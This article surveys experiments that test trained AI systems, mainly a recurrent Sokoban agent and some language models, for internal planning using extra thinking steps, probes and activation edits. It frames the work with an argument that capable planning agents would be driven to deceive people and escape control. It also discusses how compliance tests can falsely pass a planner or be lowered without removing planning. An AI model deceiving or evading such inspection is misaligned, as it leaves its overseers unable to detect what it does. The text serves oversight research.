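# Tests for internal planning in trained AI systems: extra thinking time, probes and edited plans

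## Planning, search and learned rules: what the tests try to tell apart

Tests for internal planning are experiments on trained AI systems with no built-in planner. A plan is a sequence of future actions, or of their intended effects, that a system represents before it acts. Programmers have long written planning into game-playing software by hand. AlphaZero, for example, chooses its chess moves with a search procedure that its designers specified. Since 2019, several research groups have reported signs of planning in systems that contain no such procedure, where any planning must have come from training.

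Some proposed rules about AI are hard to enforce because a system's source code does not settle whether it plans. Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, proposed that developers should not be allowed to build sufficiently capable "long-term planning agents", because such agents would have an incentive to deceive people and escape their control. Suppose a developer makes a narrower promise not to build systems that plan by search, which means generating several possible plans, predicting how each would turn out and picking the best. An inspector can read the source code to find out whether anyone programmed a search, but not whether the trained system performs one. Cohen and colleagues argue for a ban partly because they think testing is unlikely to uncover the dangerous tendencies of capable planners. But enforcing a ban on planners requires some way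 of answering a more modest question, which is whether a system plans at all.

### What the code leaves open

A neural network is a mathematical function built from many simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds the products and passes the sum through a fixed formula. The unit's output for a given input is its activation. Units are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the activations of other layers as its input. A feed-forward network sends an input through its layers once and keeps nothing afterwards. A recurrent network feeds some of its activations back into itself at the next step, so it can carry information forward.

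Reinforcement learning trains a network by trial and error. The network controls an agent that acts in an environment and receives numerical rewards, and the training algorithm adjusts the network's weights to make rewarded behaviour more likely. In model-free reinforcement learning, the designers supply neither a model of the environment, which would let the agent predict the results of its moves, nor a procedure for planning with such a model.

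Much of the research concerns one model-free agent. *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) introduced the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC) agent, a recurrent network whose activations form a grid that matches the game board. The DRC(3,3) version has three layers and runs each three times per move. Its code defines the layers and the training algorithm but contains no planner. Its moves also depend on its weights, which are all set by training. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) counted about 1.29 million of them in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*. Guez and colleagues suspected that a network with enough capacity could learn its own planning algorithm through such training.

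### Sokoban

The tests mainly used Sokoban, a Japanese puzzle game from the early 1980s whose name means "warehouse keeper". The player moves one square at a time, up, down, left or right, on a grid of floor squares and walls. Stepping into a box pushes it one square further if no wall or other box is in the way. The player cannot pull boxes. The aim is to get every box onto a target square.

In the version that researchers use, the playable area is 8 by 8 squares, with four boxes and four targets, and the agent has about 120 steps. It earns 1 point for pushing a box onto a target and 10 for finishing the level. It loses 1 point for pushing a box off a target and a small fraction of a point for each step.

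Because the player cannot pull, some pushes cannot be undone. A box in a corner stays there, and a box in a narrow passage can shut the player out from everything behind it. The mistake may not matter until many moves later, so an agent that always goes for the nearest reward will make some solvable levels impossible. The general game is PSPACE-complete, and no known method for solving such problems stays fast as the puzzles grow. Guez and colleagues trained their agents on up to 900,000 computer-generated levels and tested them on levels not used in training, so the agents could not succeed by memorising positions.

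### Rival definitions of planning

Guez and colleagues proposed using behaviour to judge whether an agent that plays Sokoban well is planning. Many definitions of planning require explicit deliberation with a model of the environment. Guez and colleagues thought this emphasised the mechanism, look-ahead, over the effect, foresight. They doubted that a definition should exclude a network that had learned from examples to copy a planner's moves almost perfectly. By their criteria, a planner should cope with new situations, learn from relatively little data, and perform better when it has more time to think.

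Anyone who can run a system can apply this definition, but it is too broad for a promise about search. The copying network might produce a planner's moves without comparing any alternatives, and its developer would then have kept the promise exactly as stated. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, raised the same difficulty about the DRC agent. Its planning-like behaviour might have come from complex learned heuristics, which are rules that map a situation to a good action without comparing possible futures.

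Bush and colleagues therefore define planning by what happens inside the agent. The agent must form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and use them to guide its actions. This is decision-time planning, meaning that the agent does it while choosing its present action. An agent that uses a model of its environment only during training, to improve its habits, does not qualify. The agent does not need a separate, identifiable world model, as long as it predicts consequences somehow. The definition is close to older ones. Classical AI treats planning as the search for a sequence of actions that leads from the current state to a goal, and one definition from neuroscience describes it as selecting actions by how desirable their outcomes are.

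Taufeeque and colleagues objected that the 2019 claim of planning had never been made precise, and they distinguished different meanings of the word. They call the sequence of actions after the present moment a plan. A causally represented plan is a stricter notion that must meet two conditions. In these conditions, zₜ is the network's activations now, sₖ is a possible state of the board at a later time k, and aₖ is the action the agent takes at that time.

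- Prediction: some simple model m can read the plan out of the activations, so that aₖ ≈ m(zₜ, sₖ) on average.
- Causality: changing zₜ changes the later actions in such a way that m still predicts them.

A plan that meets both conditions is a causally used plan, which means that altering it changes later behaviour in the way expected from the altered plan. For search, the system must also generate several plans, evaluate their predicted outcomes and select the one with the highest value. The plans may be fragments, and the search can include heuristics, or rough rules of thumb, for judging them. Taufeeque and colleagues treat it as essential that the system represents competing plans and selects among them.

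A network might hold a single plan and repair it bit by bit, without comparing it with another. If the repairs depend on predicted consequences, this could count as planning under the definition of Bush and colleagues, but it would not be search. The DRC agent is a borderline case. The 2024 study concluded, with low confidence, that the agent does not search, whereas *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) described a learned algorithm that resembles search from both ends of the route.

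### One first move, three mechanisms

The differences are easier to see in a small position modelled on Bush and colleagues' "Cutoff" levels, in which the obvious push blocks a corridor. In the diagram, # is a wall, A is the agent, B is a box, T is a target and a dot is an empty floor square.

```
#########
#..A#####
#..BT.BT#
#...#####
#...#####
#########
```

The near box is next to a target. The agent could get it onto the target in three moves by stepping left, stepping down and pushing right, but the box would then block the corridor. The agent could never get behind the far box to push it onto the far target, so the level could not be solved.

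The right first move is down, which pushes the near box out of the way. The agent can then walk along the corridor and push the far box onto its target. Afterwards it comes back, goes round below the near box, pushes it up again and then pushes it right onto its target. The solution takes 15 moves and, under the scoring above, earns 12 points minus the step penalty, compared with 1 point for the hasty route.

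At least three kinds of agent would start with that move down:

- An agent with a heuristic might have learned that a box at the mouth of an occupied corridor should go sideways. It responds to the pattern on the board, and nothing inside it represents the other 14 moves.
- An agent with a stored plan has the whole route laid out in its activations and carries out the first step. It has no second route to compare with this one.
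- An agent that searches represents both the hasty route and the long one, at least in part. It predicts that the hasty route leaves the far box out of reach, and selects the other.

The first move alone is not enough to tell these agents apart. Changing the puzzle helps a little. If the far box is already on its target, the hasty route becomes the best one, and a crude rule that reacts to any box in the corridor would waste time pushing the near box aside. But a slightly better rule that ignores boxes already on targets would handle both puzzles correctly. Well-chosen positions can rule out a particular heuristic, but it is much harder to rule out every heuristic that training might have produced.

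### Extra computation, decoding and editing

Researchers have tried three families of test, each needing more access to the system than the last. The simplest gives the agent extra thinking steps, in which it sees the same observation again and computes but takes no action. The tester counts how many levels the agent solves with and without these steps. This requires only a copy of the system that the tester can run and keep from acting, not access to its activations. Guez and colleagues found an improvement of about 5% on medium-difficulty levels. In the position above, a telling result would be for the agent to plug the corridor when it has to move at once but push the box aside after extra thinking steps.

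Decoding tests use probes, which are small, usually linear classifiers trained to read a chosen piece of information from a network's activations. Researchers record the activations at one moment, note what the agent did later, and train the probe to predict that behavior from the activations. A linear probe computes a score wₖ · g for each possible answer k, where g is the list of activations and wₖ is a list of learned weights, and picks the answer with the highest score. In Sokoban, a probe might predict in which direction, if any, a box will next leave a given square. With five possible answers and 32 activations per square, such a probe has only 160 weights, so it has little capacity to work out the answer by itself. Bush and colleagues also trained comparison probes on the bare board, because some future moves are predictable from the position alone. A decoding test requires recorded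 activations from many games and a reasonable guess about the form in which the network might store a plan.

Even an accurate probe may be reading information that the network never uses. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) make this point and follow earlier work in requiring an intervention, which is a deliberate change to the activations while the network runs. One common form, steering, adds a chosen direction to the activations. Another, activation patching, replaces an activation with one recorded in a run on a different input. The tester can steer with the probe's own weights, since adding wₖ to g raises the score for answer k. In the position above, the tester would change the entry for the near box from "down" to "right" and see whether the agent walks round the box and pushes it right. The tester needs permission to change the network's activations as well as read them.

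If editing an agent's internal plan changes its behavior in the intended way, that is good evidence that the plan helps cause the behavior. It does not show that the agent compared the plan with others, because an agent with one stored plan could respond to the edit in the same way as an agent that searches. Evidence of search has to include some trace of the plans the agent rejected and of how it ranked them.

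### Pass marks and the two kinds of error

So far these are research methods, and a researcher can report a mixed result. A compliance test must produce a pass or a fail against a fixed mark, because it is used to decide whether a system obeys a rule, here a rule against planning by search. For instance, an inspector might fail any system that solves over two percentage points more levels after five thinking steps.

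Such a test can raise a false alarm by flagging a system that does not plan. In a recurrent network, information may need several rounds of computation to spread across the board, and Guez and colleagues added a shortcut to the DRC agent to speed this up. A plain heuristic could therefore choose better moves after a pause, once information from the whole board has reached it, and be wrongly flagged. If the rule forbids only search, flagging an agent that follows a single plan without weighing alternatives is also a false alarm.

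A test gives a false pass when it clears a system that does plan. Bush and colleagues studied a smaller DRC agent, with one layer that runs nine times per move, and both probes and edits gave evidence of planning. Five thinking steps let the agent solve only 0.8% more medium-difficulty levels, so the two-point mark would clear it. They also report evidence of planning in a ResNet, a type of feed-forward network. Extra thinking steps can't reveal planning in a ResNet, because a feed-forward network gives the same output every time it sees the same board.

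A lower pass mark would catch the small DRC agent but cause more false alarms. Where to set it depends on which error does more harm. A false alarm burdens a developer who has kept the promise. After a false pass, the kind of system that the rule is meant to prevent goes into use, and later safety tests may not catch it either if Cohen and colleagues are right about how little testing can uncover in capable planners.

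## 2019 to 2024: extra thinking steps in Sokoban agents

The DRC agent can use extra thinking steps because its memory carries the result of one round of computation over to the next.

### How the DRC agent computes a move

At time step t the agent receives an image of the board, xₜ. Two convolutional layers turn the image into iₜ, a grid with 32 numbers for each of the 10 by 10 squares, including the surrounding wall. A convolution computes each square's new values from the old values of that square and its neighbours. It uses the same weights across the board, so whatever the network learns about a box next to a wall in one place applies everywhere else.

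The grid goes into a stack of D memory layers of a type called ConvLSTM. Each layer keeps two grids of its own: a cell state c, which is its longer-term memory, and an output h, which other layers can use. Every time the layer runs, it updates both, square by square:

- new c = keep × old c + write × candidate
- new h = release × tanh(new c)

The candidate is new information that the layer might store, and tanh is a function that maps any number to one between −1 and 1. Keep, write and release are gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that control how much old memory the layer keeps, how much new information it adds and how much it passes on. The layer computes the candidate and the gates by convolution from the encoded board, its own previous output and the output of the layer below. The bottom layer uses the top layer's previous output in place of the output from below.

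Guez and colleagues write s for all the memory in the stack and f_θ for one run through its D layers, where θ stands for the weights. The agent applies this function N times before each move:

sₜ = f_θ(f_θ(… f_θ(sₜ₋₁, iₜ) …, iₜ), iₜ)

For DRC(3,3), which has three layers and runs them three times, this is f_θ(f_θ(f_θ(sₜ₋₁, iₜ), iₜ), iₜ). Each layer has its own weights, which it reuses in every run and at every move. The agent performs nine layers of computation in sequence between seeing the board and moving. A small feed-forward network then takes the top layer's output and the encoded board, and produces a probability for each action and an estimate of future reward.

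Each thinking step applies the stack f_θ another N times, so an agent given n thinking steps applies it N(n + 1) times before its first real move. With six thinking steps, DRC(3,3) applies it 21 times instead of three.

### Success on new levels and with little data

Guez and colleagues measured all three abilities they expected of a planner. To test how well the DRC agent handles new situations, they compared it with other networks on unfamiliar Sokoban levels. The table shows the share of levels solved after 20 million and 1 billion training steps.

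| Network | 20 million steps | 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | 80% | 99% |
| ResNet | 14% | 96% |
| Plain convolutional network | 25% | 92% |
| I2A | 21% | 84% |
| LSTM without a grid | 5% | 74% |

I2A, the imagination-augmented agent, learns a model of the game and uses it to simulate future moves. It is the only network in the table with look-ahead built in, but it solved fewer levels than two networks that may not look ahead, one of them a plain convolutional network with no memory. Guez and colleagues trained their own version of I2A. Its original developers had reported 90% under somewhat different conditions, which is still below the plain network's 92%. A high score on new levels is therefore weak evidence of planning.

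The DRC agent also handled more boxes than it was trained on. When Guez and colleagues raised the number from four to seven, the success rate of DRC(3,3) fell by 3.5%. The success rate of DRC(1,1), which has a single layer and runs it once per move, fell by 18.5%. The original I2A study had reported a 34% drop in the same setting.

To measure data efficiency, Guez and colleagues cut the training set from 900,000 levels to 10,000. DRC(3,3) then did 6.5% worse on new levels than on its training levels, while DRC(1,1) did 33.5% worse. DRC(3,3) may have learned a method while DRC(1,1) memorised answers, but its advantage may also come from its larger size and greater amount of computation, whether or not it plans. It also did better on new levels when they trained both networks to copy an expert's moves. Varying the thinking time gives a more direct test of planning, because the weights stay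 fixed and only the amount of computation changes.

### Making the agent wait

Guez and colleagues made trained agents do nothing for up to 10 steps at the start of each level. They tested five trained networks on the same 5,000 medium-difficulty levels. The DRC networks solved about 5% more levels with the extra steps. A simpler LSTM network, which is also recurrent, did not improve with the same extra time, so memory alone does not produce the gain. Guez and colleagues concluded that the DRC networks had learned a strategy that is computed and refined through a series of identical steps, and they regard this as an essential property of a planning algorithm.

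The way they chose the levels probably increased the benefit of extra thinking steps. They kept a level as medium-difficulty only if a small DRC agent, whose memory they wiped at every time step, failed to solve it in ten attempts. An agent without memory can't continue a calculation from one step to the next, so the filter favours levels on which a longer calculation is useful. DRC(3,3) already solves 99% of the unfiltered levels, so it could gain at most one percentage point on them.

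Garriga-Alonso, Taufeeque and Gleave (2024), in *Planning behavior in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, repeated the experiment with a DRC(3,3) agent they had trained for about 2 billion steps. All three also co-wrote the 2024 study by Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues. They tested the agent on 50,000 medium-difficulty levels, showing it the first observation up to 16 extra times before letting it act. Without these thinking steps, it solved 76.6% of the levels. Its success rate peaked at 81.3% with six steps, a gain of 4.7 percentage points, equal to about a fifth of the levels it had been failing.

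The 2025 study by Taufeeque and colleagues attributes the 4.7% gain to Guez and colleagues, with ten repeats of the first observation. However, the replication measured that gain, and it used six repeats. Guez and colleagues tried at most ten repeats and reported a gain of "about 5%", so the 2025 study seems to have merged the two results.

Despite the net gain, the extra thinking steps also made some results worse. The agent solved 6.87% of the levels only with six thinking steps and 2.23% only without them. With the steps, it earned more reward on a further 18.98%, usually because it found a shorter solution, and less on 5.26%. It solved about half of the levels with the same reward either way. A search that kept the best route found so far should seldom lose a level by running longer. The losses fit better with a process that keeps revising one route and sometimes makes it worse, although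 a search that evaluates routes poorly could also produce them.

### Which levels need more time

To see whether harder levels benefit more from extra thinking steps, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues solved each level with A\*, a standard search algorithm. A\* explores positions in order of the moves made so far plus an estimate of the moves still needed. The estimate was the sum of the distances from each box to its nearest target. Each level took between a few seconds and 15 minutes to solve. They measured difficulty by the length of the shortest solution and by the number of positions A\* expanded to find it.

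Levels that the agent first solved after more thinking steps had longer optimal solutions on average, but the number of positions A\* expanded had only a weak and noisy relation to the steps needed. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues suggest that the agent relies on different heuristics from the ones they gave A\*, so a level with many tempting wrong turns for A\* may have few for the agent. Another possible explanation is that the agent doesn't work through alternatives one after another as A\* does. If it built a single route a few squares at a time, thinking time would depend much more on the length of the route than on the number of alternatives. The correlation can't show which explanation is right.

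The benefit of extra thinking time was already strong after 70 million training steps, about 3.5% of the total, and grew slightly until 200 million. After that it stayed level on hard puzzles and slowly shrank on medium ones, even though the agent kept improving at both and was much stronger by the end of training.

### How waiting prevents a greedy push

Garriga-Alonso and colleagues suspected that an agent without thinking time finds a quick solution for some of the boxes and carries it out at once, which can make the level impossible to solve. Acting quickly may still give a higher average score, because their version of the game deducts 0.1 points per step. An agent that solves most levels quickly may therefore outscore one that pauses on every level to solve a few more.

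One example level has four boxes, A to D, each with its own target in the best solution. Without thinking steps, the agent first pushes C one square to the right and then goes back for A. By then B can no longer reach its target. The agent puts C and D on their targets and then mostly stands idle. After six thinking steps, the agent begins with A, which leaves room for B, and solves the level. Only the first push has to change. Once the agent has chosen it well, the network can finish the rest of its calculation while the agent walks.

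To check whether this was typical, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues recorded when each box reached a target. On levels that the agent solved with six thinking steps but not without them, extra thinking made it place the first three boxes later and the fourth sooner. Across all levels, thinking made it place every box sooner. So the agent puts off early rewards on levels where taking them would stop it from placing the remaining boxes, rather than becoming slower and more careful in general.

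This is better evidence of foresight than the 4.7 points alone, because it shows what the extra computation changes. But it does not show that the agent compares a hasty route with a patient one, since a heuristic that chooses better once information has spread across the board could produce the same pattern.

### Pacing

In another example, the agent solves the level without extra thinking steps, but it first spends many moves walking down, up, down again and back without touching a box. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues call this behaviour pacing. If the agent first gets six thinking steps, it goes straight to the first box and plays the same solution. The agent had no action for standing still during training, so it could gain time only by walking somewhere and coming back.

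The researchers counted a cycle whenever the agent returned to an earlier position without having moved a box. After merging overlapping cycles, they counted 13,702 on the medium-difficulty levels. Most began within the first five steps, when a wrong push is most likely to spoil the level. Forcing the agent to think for six steps at the start removed about 75% of these early cycles.

They also froze the board for N thinking steps later in the game, just as the agent was about to begin a cycle of N steps. In at least 60% of levels, the agent then made the same moves for at least 30 steps as it had without the pause. The median full solution on the training levels is 30 steps long. In 82% of cases, the agent did not begin another cycle in the N steps after the pause. So in most cycles the agent benefits from the extra computation, not from the moves themselves. The agent's plan, as measured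 by a probe, also improved faster during cycles than at comparable moments outside them.

In a further experiment, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues trained new agents for 800 million steps with an extra action, a no-op, that leaves everything where it is. The penalty was always 0.1 points for a move and between 0.05 and 0.1 for a no-op, depending on the agent. Agents with a smaller no-op penalty used no-ops more often, but the total number of steps they spent on cycles and no-ops stayed roughly the same. The agents seem to need a certain amount of time and to take it in whichever way loses the fewest points. If the cycles were just clumsy walking, the agents would have no reason to replace them with no-ops.

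Garriga-Alonso and colleagues describe most of the cycles as deliberate, which goes a little further than this evidence supports. They trained a probe to detect from the activations whether the agent was in a cycle, and it did only modestly better than a constant guess. The agent may therefore have no separate signal that it needs more time. It could wander because no push stands out yet, and training may have kept the habit because it leads to better pushes. Either way, training has rewarded the agent for computing longer before it commits to a push, despite the penalty for every step.

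Pacing makes the thinking-step test harder to interpret. The test measures gain as the share of levels solved with extra steps minus the share solved without them. If an agent paces on a difficult level and then solves it, the level counts in both shares and adds nothing to the gain. An agent that always took as much time as it needed would show no gain, however much it planned. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues think this partly explains why the benefit on medium levels shrinks late in training, as the agent's heuristics improve, so it needs to think on fewer levels, and it also gets better at pausing when it does need to think.

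The thinking-step test therefore measures how short of thinking time an agent is, which is only loosely related to whether it plans. A developer could reduce the gain from extra steps without removing any planning, for instance by letting the agent choose to do nothing for little penalty during training. An inspector using the test would also have to count the agent's own pauses and check whether it still solves the levels when it cannot pause.

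The measured benefit of extra thinking steps also depends on the levels chosen. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues adapted their agent to boards of other sizes and tested it on published collections of Sokoban puzzles with up to 128 thinking steps. On one collection of 52 levels, two thinking steps raised its success rate from 28.8% to 36.5%. On a second collection, of 60 levels, it solved 85%, and no number of thinking steps improved on that. One puzzle in a third collection needed all 128 steps. These gains come from small collections and from the best of several settings, so chance may have inflated some of them. Still, an inspector using a threshold of two percentage points could flag or clear the same agent depending on the puzzles chosen.

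### Networks that cannot wait

The thinking-step test doesn't work on the ResNet because it is a feed-forward network. A tester could lengthen its computation only by adding and training new layers, which would make it a different network. The ResNet in the replication had nine blocks of layers and solved 97.9% of the unfiltered test levels, compared with 99.3% for DRC(3,3).

The ResNet cannot take extra thinking steps, but it also seems to plan. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues compared it with DRC(3,3) at many points during training. Whenever the two had the same success rate on unfiltered levels, they also did about equally well on medium and hard ones. If recurrence allowed a special kind of foresight, the DRC agent should have done better on the hard levels. Later probes found signs of a plan inside the ResNet too. Its nine blocks seem to do much of the same work in a single pass as the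 DRC agent does with recurrence.

### Gains without planning

Extra time can improve a network's performance even when the network isn't planning. Suppose a network has to mark all the floor squares in the agent's room. It could begin with the agent's square and, in each round, mark every floor square next to one already marked. A long, winding room takes more rounds than a small one, so a network that stopped too early would miss squares that it would have marked with more time. It would do this without representing future actions or comparing outcomes. A Sokoban heuristic that relied on such a map, perhaps to check whether the agent can get behind a box, would improve with thinking steps for the same reason.

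Researchers have measured the effect of extra computation in language models. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and runs once through a fixed number of layers for each token. At every position, its layers can also use activations from earlier positions. Models often do better when they write out their reasoning before the answer, but this gives them both more computation and intermediate results to read. To isolate the effect of the computation, researchers forbid written reasoning and put meaningless tokens between the question and the answer.

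Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Think before you speak*, built extra thinking time into training by inserting a special pause token at random places in the training text. The model had to predict the real text but not the pauses. According to *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026), models that had pauses throughout their main training improved on a range of benchmarks, but adding pauses only in a final round of training gave mixed results.

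In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) used ordinary filler, such as a row of dots. They noted that the commercial models Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better with filler than when answering directly. Small models could learn to use filler, but only through special training on problems that split into parts a model can work on in parallel. Pfau and colleagues warned against assuming that larger models would fail in the same way.

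By 2025, some language models answered more accurately when given filler tokens before the answer. In Redwood Research's *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens*, Greenblatt had Claude Opus 4.5 answer fairly easy competition maths problems immediately, without written reasoning. It got 45% right, and 51% when a count such as "1 2 3" came between the problem and the answer. Repeating the problem several times had a similar effect, though the model may also benefit from rereading it.

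Brauer and colleagues found larger gains in two models with public weights, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. For each task, the table shows the share of correct answers without filler and with the best filler they report.

| Task | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Add two recalled facts, such as the atomic numbers of two elements | 21% to 24% | 27% to 36% |
| Find a letter in a name that the model must first recall | 61% to 70% | 69% to 75% |
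| Solve a chain of simple equations | 31% to 61% | 18% to 36% |

Filler before the question did not help, as one would expect if the models use the extra positions to work on the question. To test this, Brauer and colleagues took pairs of equation problems with the same arithmetic but a different value for one variable. They copied DeepSeek V3's stored activations for 100 dots from the first problem into its run on the second. The first problem's answer rose from about 236th to about 15th place in the model's ranking of possible answers. The model's answer changed in 35% of pairs, but it matched the first problem's answer in only 6%. So the dots held intermediate results that the model used, though it did not depend on them completely.

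Some gains from filler do not come from extra work on the problem. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, 2026) tested 13 models on multiplication, nested arithmetic and counting the variables in a piece of code, and found gains of up to 13 percentage points. In one multiplication test with Qwen3-235B, the gain remained when they stopped the filler positions from reading the question, so computation at those positions could not have been about that question. They suggest that the filler may have changed how the model spreads its attention over the text.

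Filler is also only a rough counterpart to a thinking step. Each thinking step lets the DRC agent continue from its last result, which lengthens the chain of computation. In a language model, a layer can use only what lower layers have computed at earlier positions, so the number of layers still limits how many operations can run in sequence. Filler mainly adds room for parallel operations. A closer counterpart is a design by Hao and colleagues (2024) that, as Baherwani and colleagues describe it, feeds the model's last internal state back in as its next input. This lengthens the chain, but the model needs special training to use it.

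None of the tasks that Brauer and colleagues or Baherwani and colleagues used requires planning. The model has to recall facts, do sums, find letters or count, but never choose between courses of action. In the equation task, each value follows from the one before, so there is only one path to take. Competition maths may involve trying different approaches, but a rise from 45% to 51% does not show that the model compared any. These experiments leave open whether language models plan on other tasks. They do show that a test could be badly wrong if it treated a large enough gain from extra computation as evidence of planning. DeepSeek V3 had no actions to plan in the equation task, yet it gained 30 percentage points, more than six times the DRC agent's gain in Sokoban.

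## 2023 to 2025: decoding future actions with probes

*Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023), an early attempt to decode what a network will do later, tested whether a language model's activations at one position contain information about words beyond the next one. The researchers used GPT-J-6B, which has 28 layers. Each layer produces a hidden state, a list of 4,096 numbers, for each token. After "Madison Square Garden is located in", the model continues with "New York City". The model uses the hidden state at "in" to predict "New", and the question was whether that hidden state also contains information about "York".

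They first trained linear probes to predict the later token from the hidden state. They also copied the hidden state into a run on unrelated text and let the model continue. The most successful version of this used a learned prompt, ten artificial tokens placed in front and trained to bring out what the hidden state contained. Its accuracy on the token after next was over 48%, compared with 20.1% for a baseline that used only the frequencies of word pairs. The linear probes did little better than the baseline. Where the last token of the original text had at least four characters, the probes got about 24%, compared with 52% for the learned prompt.

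Unlike a linear probe, the learned prompt runs the hidden state through the model's remaining layers, which may do some of the predicting, and it has the tokens in between in its input. For example, the model already has "New" when it predicts "York". Pal and colleagues also tested only positions where the model had predicted the next token correctly, which favours predictable text. Accuracy rose from 26% where the model was least confident about the next token to 95% where it was most confident. Completing a familiar phrase does not require a plan, so these results show only that a hidden state can contain information about later output. Sokoban is a harder test, because the right push can depend on consequences dozens of moves away.

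### Training and scoring the Sokoban probes

Bush and colleagues guessed that an agent planning in Sokoban would keep track of two things for every square of the board:

- **Agent approach direction:** the direction from which the agent will next enter the square, or "never" if it will not enter it again.
- **Box push direction:** the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square, or "never".

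The correct labels are known only after a level ends, so Bush and colleagues let a trained DRC(3,3) agent play 3,000 levels, recorded its activations at every move, and added the labels after each level. They used another 1,000 levels for testing. The labels change during a game, because a square's label becomes "never" once the agent has crossed that square for the last time.

For each square, the probe gets the 32 numbers that one layer's cell state holds for it. Bush and colleagues took them after the last of the three runs through the network's layers before a move. They call each run an internal tick. The probe turns its scores wₖ · g for the five labels into probabilities:

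P(k) = exp(wₖ · g) / Σⱼ exp(wⱼ · g)

Training adjusts the 160 weights to make the correct labels more probable. The probe uses the same weights for every square, so it cannot memorise what usually happens in a particular part of the board.

Accuracy would be a poor way to score such a probe, because the agent never enters most squares again and pushes boxes off even fewer. Bush and colleagues used macro F1 instead. For each label, precision P is the share of the probe's uses of that label that are correct, and recall R is the share of squares with that label that the probe finds. The F1 score combines them:

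F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Macro F1 is the plain average of the five F1 scores, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. Suppose 80 of 100 squares are "never" and each of the four directions applies to five. A probe that always predicts "never" is 80% accurate. Its F1 is 0.89 for "never" but zero for each direction, so its macro F1 is 0.18.

According to *Interpreting planning in model-free RL*, Bush's summary of the work, the probes scored above 0.8 for agent directions and above 0.86 for box directions at every layer. Comparison probes trained on the bare board scored 0.2 and 0.25. A probe that always answers "never" cannot score above 0.2, so the comparison probes had learned almost nothing.

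A linear probe that gets only a square and perhaps its neighbours is an easy baseline to beat, because it has no information about a box on the other side of the board. The network's activations at the same square may combine information from the whole board, because the network has run its convolutions many times. The large gap therefore shows that the agent's network computes something about the future that is not visible in a square's immediate surroundings, but it does not show what kind of computation the network uses.

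Bush and colleagues also trained larger probes on the activations of three-by-three patches. These were barely more accurate than the single-square probes, although using larger patches helped the board-only probes considerably. The network therefore seems to store each prediction at the matching square rather than across several squares.

Taufeeque and colleagues trained similar probes on their own DRC(3,3) agent, using levels that an agent cannot solve by going for the nearest reward.

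| | Bush and colleagues | Taufeeque and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Levels | Unfiltered | Hard |
| Activations per square | 32, from one layer | 192, from all three layers |
| Agent label | Direction from which it enters | Direction in which it leaves |
| Score for agent directions | Above 0.8 | 72.3% |
| Score for box directions | Above 0.86 | 86.4% |

The scores are not directly comparable. Taufeeque and colleagues calculated F1 by treating each label as a separate yes-or-no question. They also left out the first five steps of each level because the plan was still forming, and omitting them probably raised the scores.

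The box probe predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened, which is longer than a typical solution on the training levels. This figure appears to measure only the share of actual moves that the probe predicted, whereas F1 also penalises predicted moves that never happened. Agent directions may be harder to predict because the agent often has several equally good routes from one push to the next.

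A map of arrows shows where each box will go but not which box will go first, and in Sokoban the order can decide whether the level is solvable. Taufeeque and colleagues trained separate probes for the next box the agent would move and the next target it would fill. These scored 74.2% and 54.3%, respectively. The boxes' routes are therefore easier to decode than the order in which the agent will move them, at least with linear probes.

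### Decoded plans that improve with time

Probes can also show how the agent's plan changes during thinking steps. Bush and colleagues held the agent still for the first five steps of each of 1,000 levels, which gave it 15 extra internal ticks per level. They decoded its plan after each tick and compared it with what the agent then did. The macro F1 rose over the 15 ticks for both agent and box directions. Taufeeque and colleagues likewise found that the decoded plan became longer and more accurate with thinking time, even over the three ticks of a single step.

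The agent also tends to pace when its decoded plan is poor, and the plan improves faster while it paces. On hard levels, the box probe's F1 was 51% at the start of a cycle, compared with 68% at the same time step in games where the agent was not pacing. F1 rose by 0.96 points per step during cycles and by 0.60 outside them.

Some decoded plans change substantially. In one of Bush and colleagues' examples, the probe first decodes a plan to push a box along a corridor by the shortest route. This would block the corridor and stop the agent from getting below the box for the final push. A few ticks later, the probe decodes a longer route that works. In another example, the decoded plan first has two boxes going to the same target, then has one of them going to a different target. Bush and colleagues take such changes as signs that the agent evaluates its plans.

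Taufeeque and colleagues saw revisions too, but they found no sign that the network represented two plans at once. They also failed to train a probe to decode the agent's value estimate for each plan. Repairing a single plan would explain the revisions without any comparison between alternatives.

Bush argues in the summary that iterative planning would become more accurate with time, whereas there is no reason to expect this of a heuristic that simply looks up a good action. But, as with the thinking-step test, a heuristic that depends on information spreading across the board would improve too. Part of the rise may also come from how Bush and colleagues trained the probes, which was on activations from ordinary play. The network's memory is nearly empty at the start of a level, so the probes may be less accurate on those early activations because they differ from the training data.

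Bush and colleagues then compared the probe results with the benefit of thinking steps, using copies of the agent saved after every million training steps, up to 50 million. For each copy, they measured the probes' macro F1 and how many more of 1,000 medium-difficulty levels it solved when given five thinking steps. The two measures were strongly correlated. Copies whose plans were hard to decode gained little from the extra time, and the gain became reliable only once the plans were easy to decode.

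We would expect this correlation if the agent used the extra time to improve the decoded plan. But nearly everything about an agent improves early in training, so two abilities can improve together without one depending on the other. The 50 copies also all come from the early part of a single training run. In Garriga-Alonso and colleagues' agent, the gain on medium levels shrank later in training, so the correlation might be weaker over a full run.

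### Why a decodable future is not a plan

Future actions can be decoded whenever they are predictable. Suppose an agent follows a fixed policy π, which gives its action on any board, in a game with no chance events. Let F(s) be the board that results when the agent makes its usual move on board s. The agent's action k steps from now is then

aₜ₊ₖ = π(Fᵏ(sₜ))

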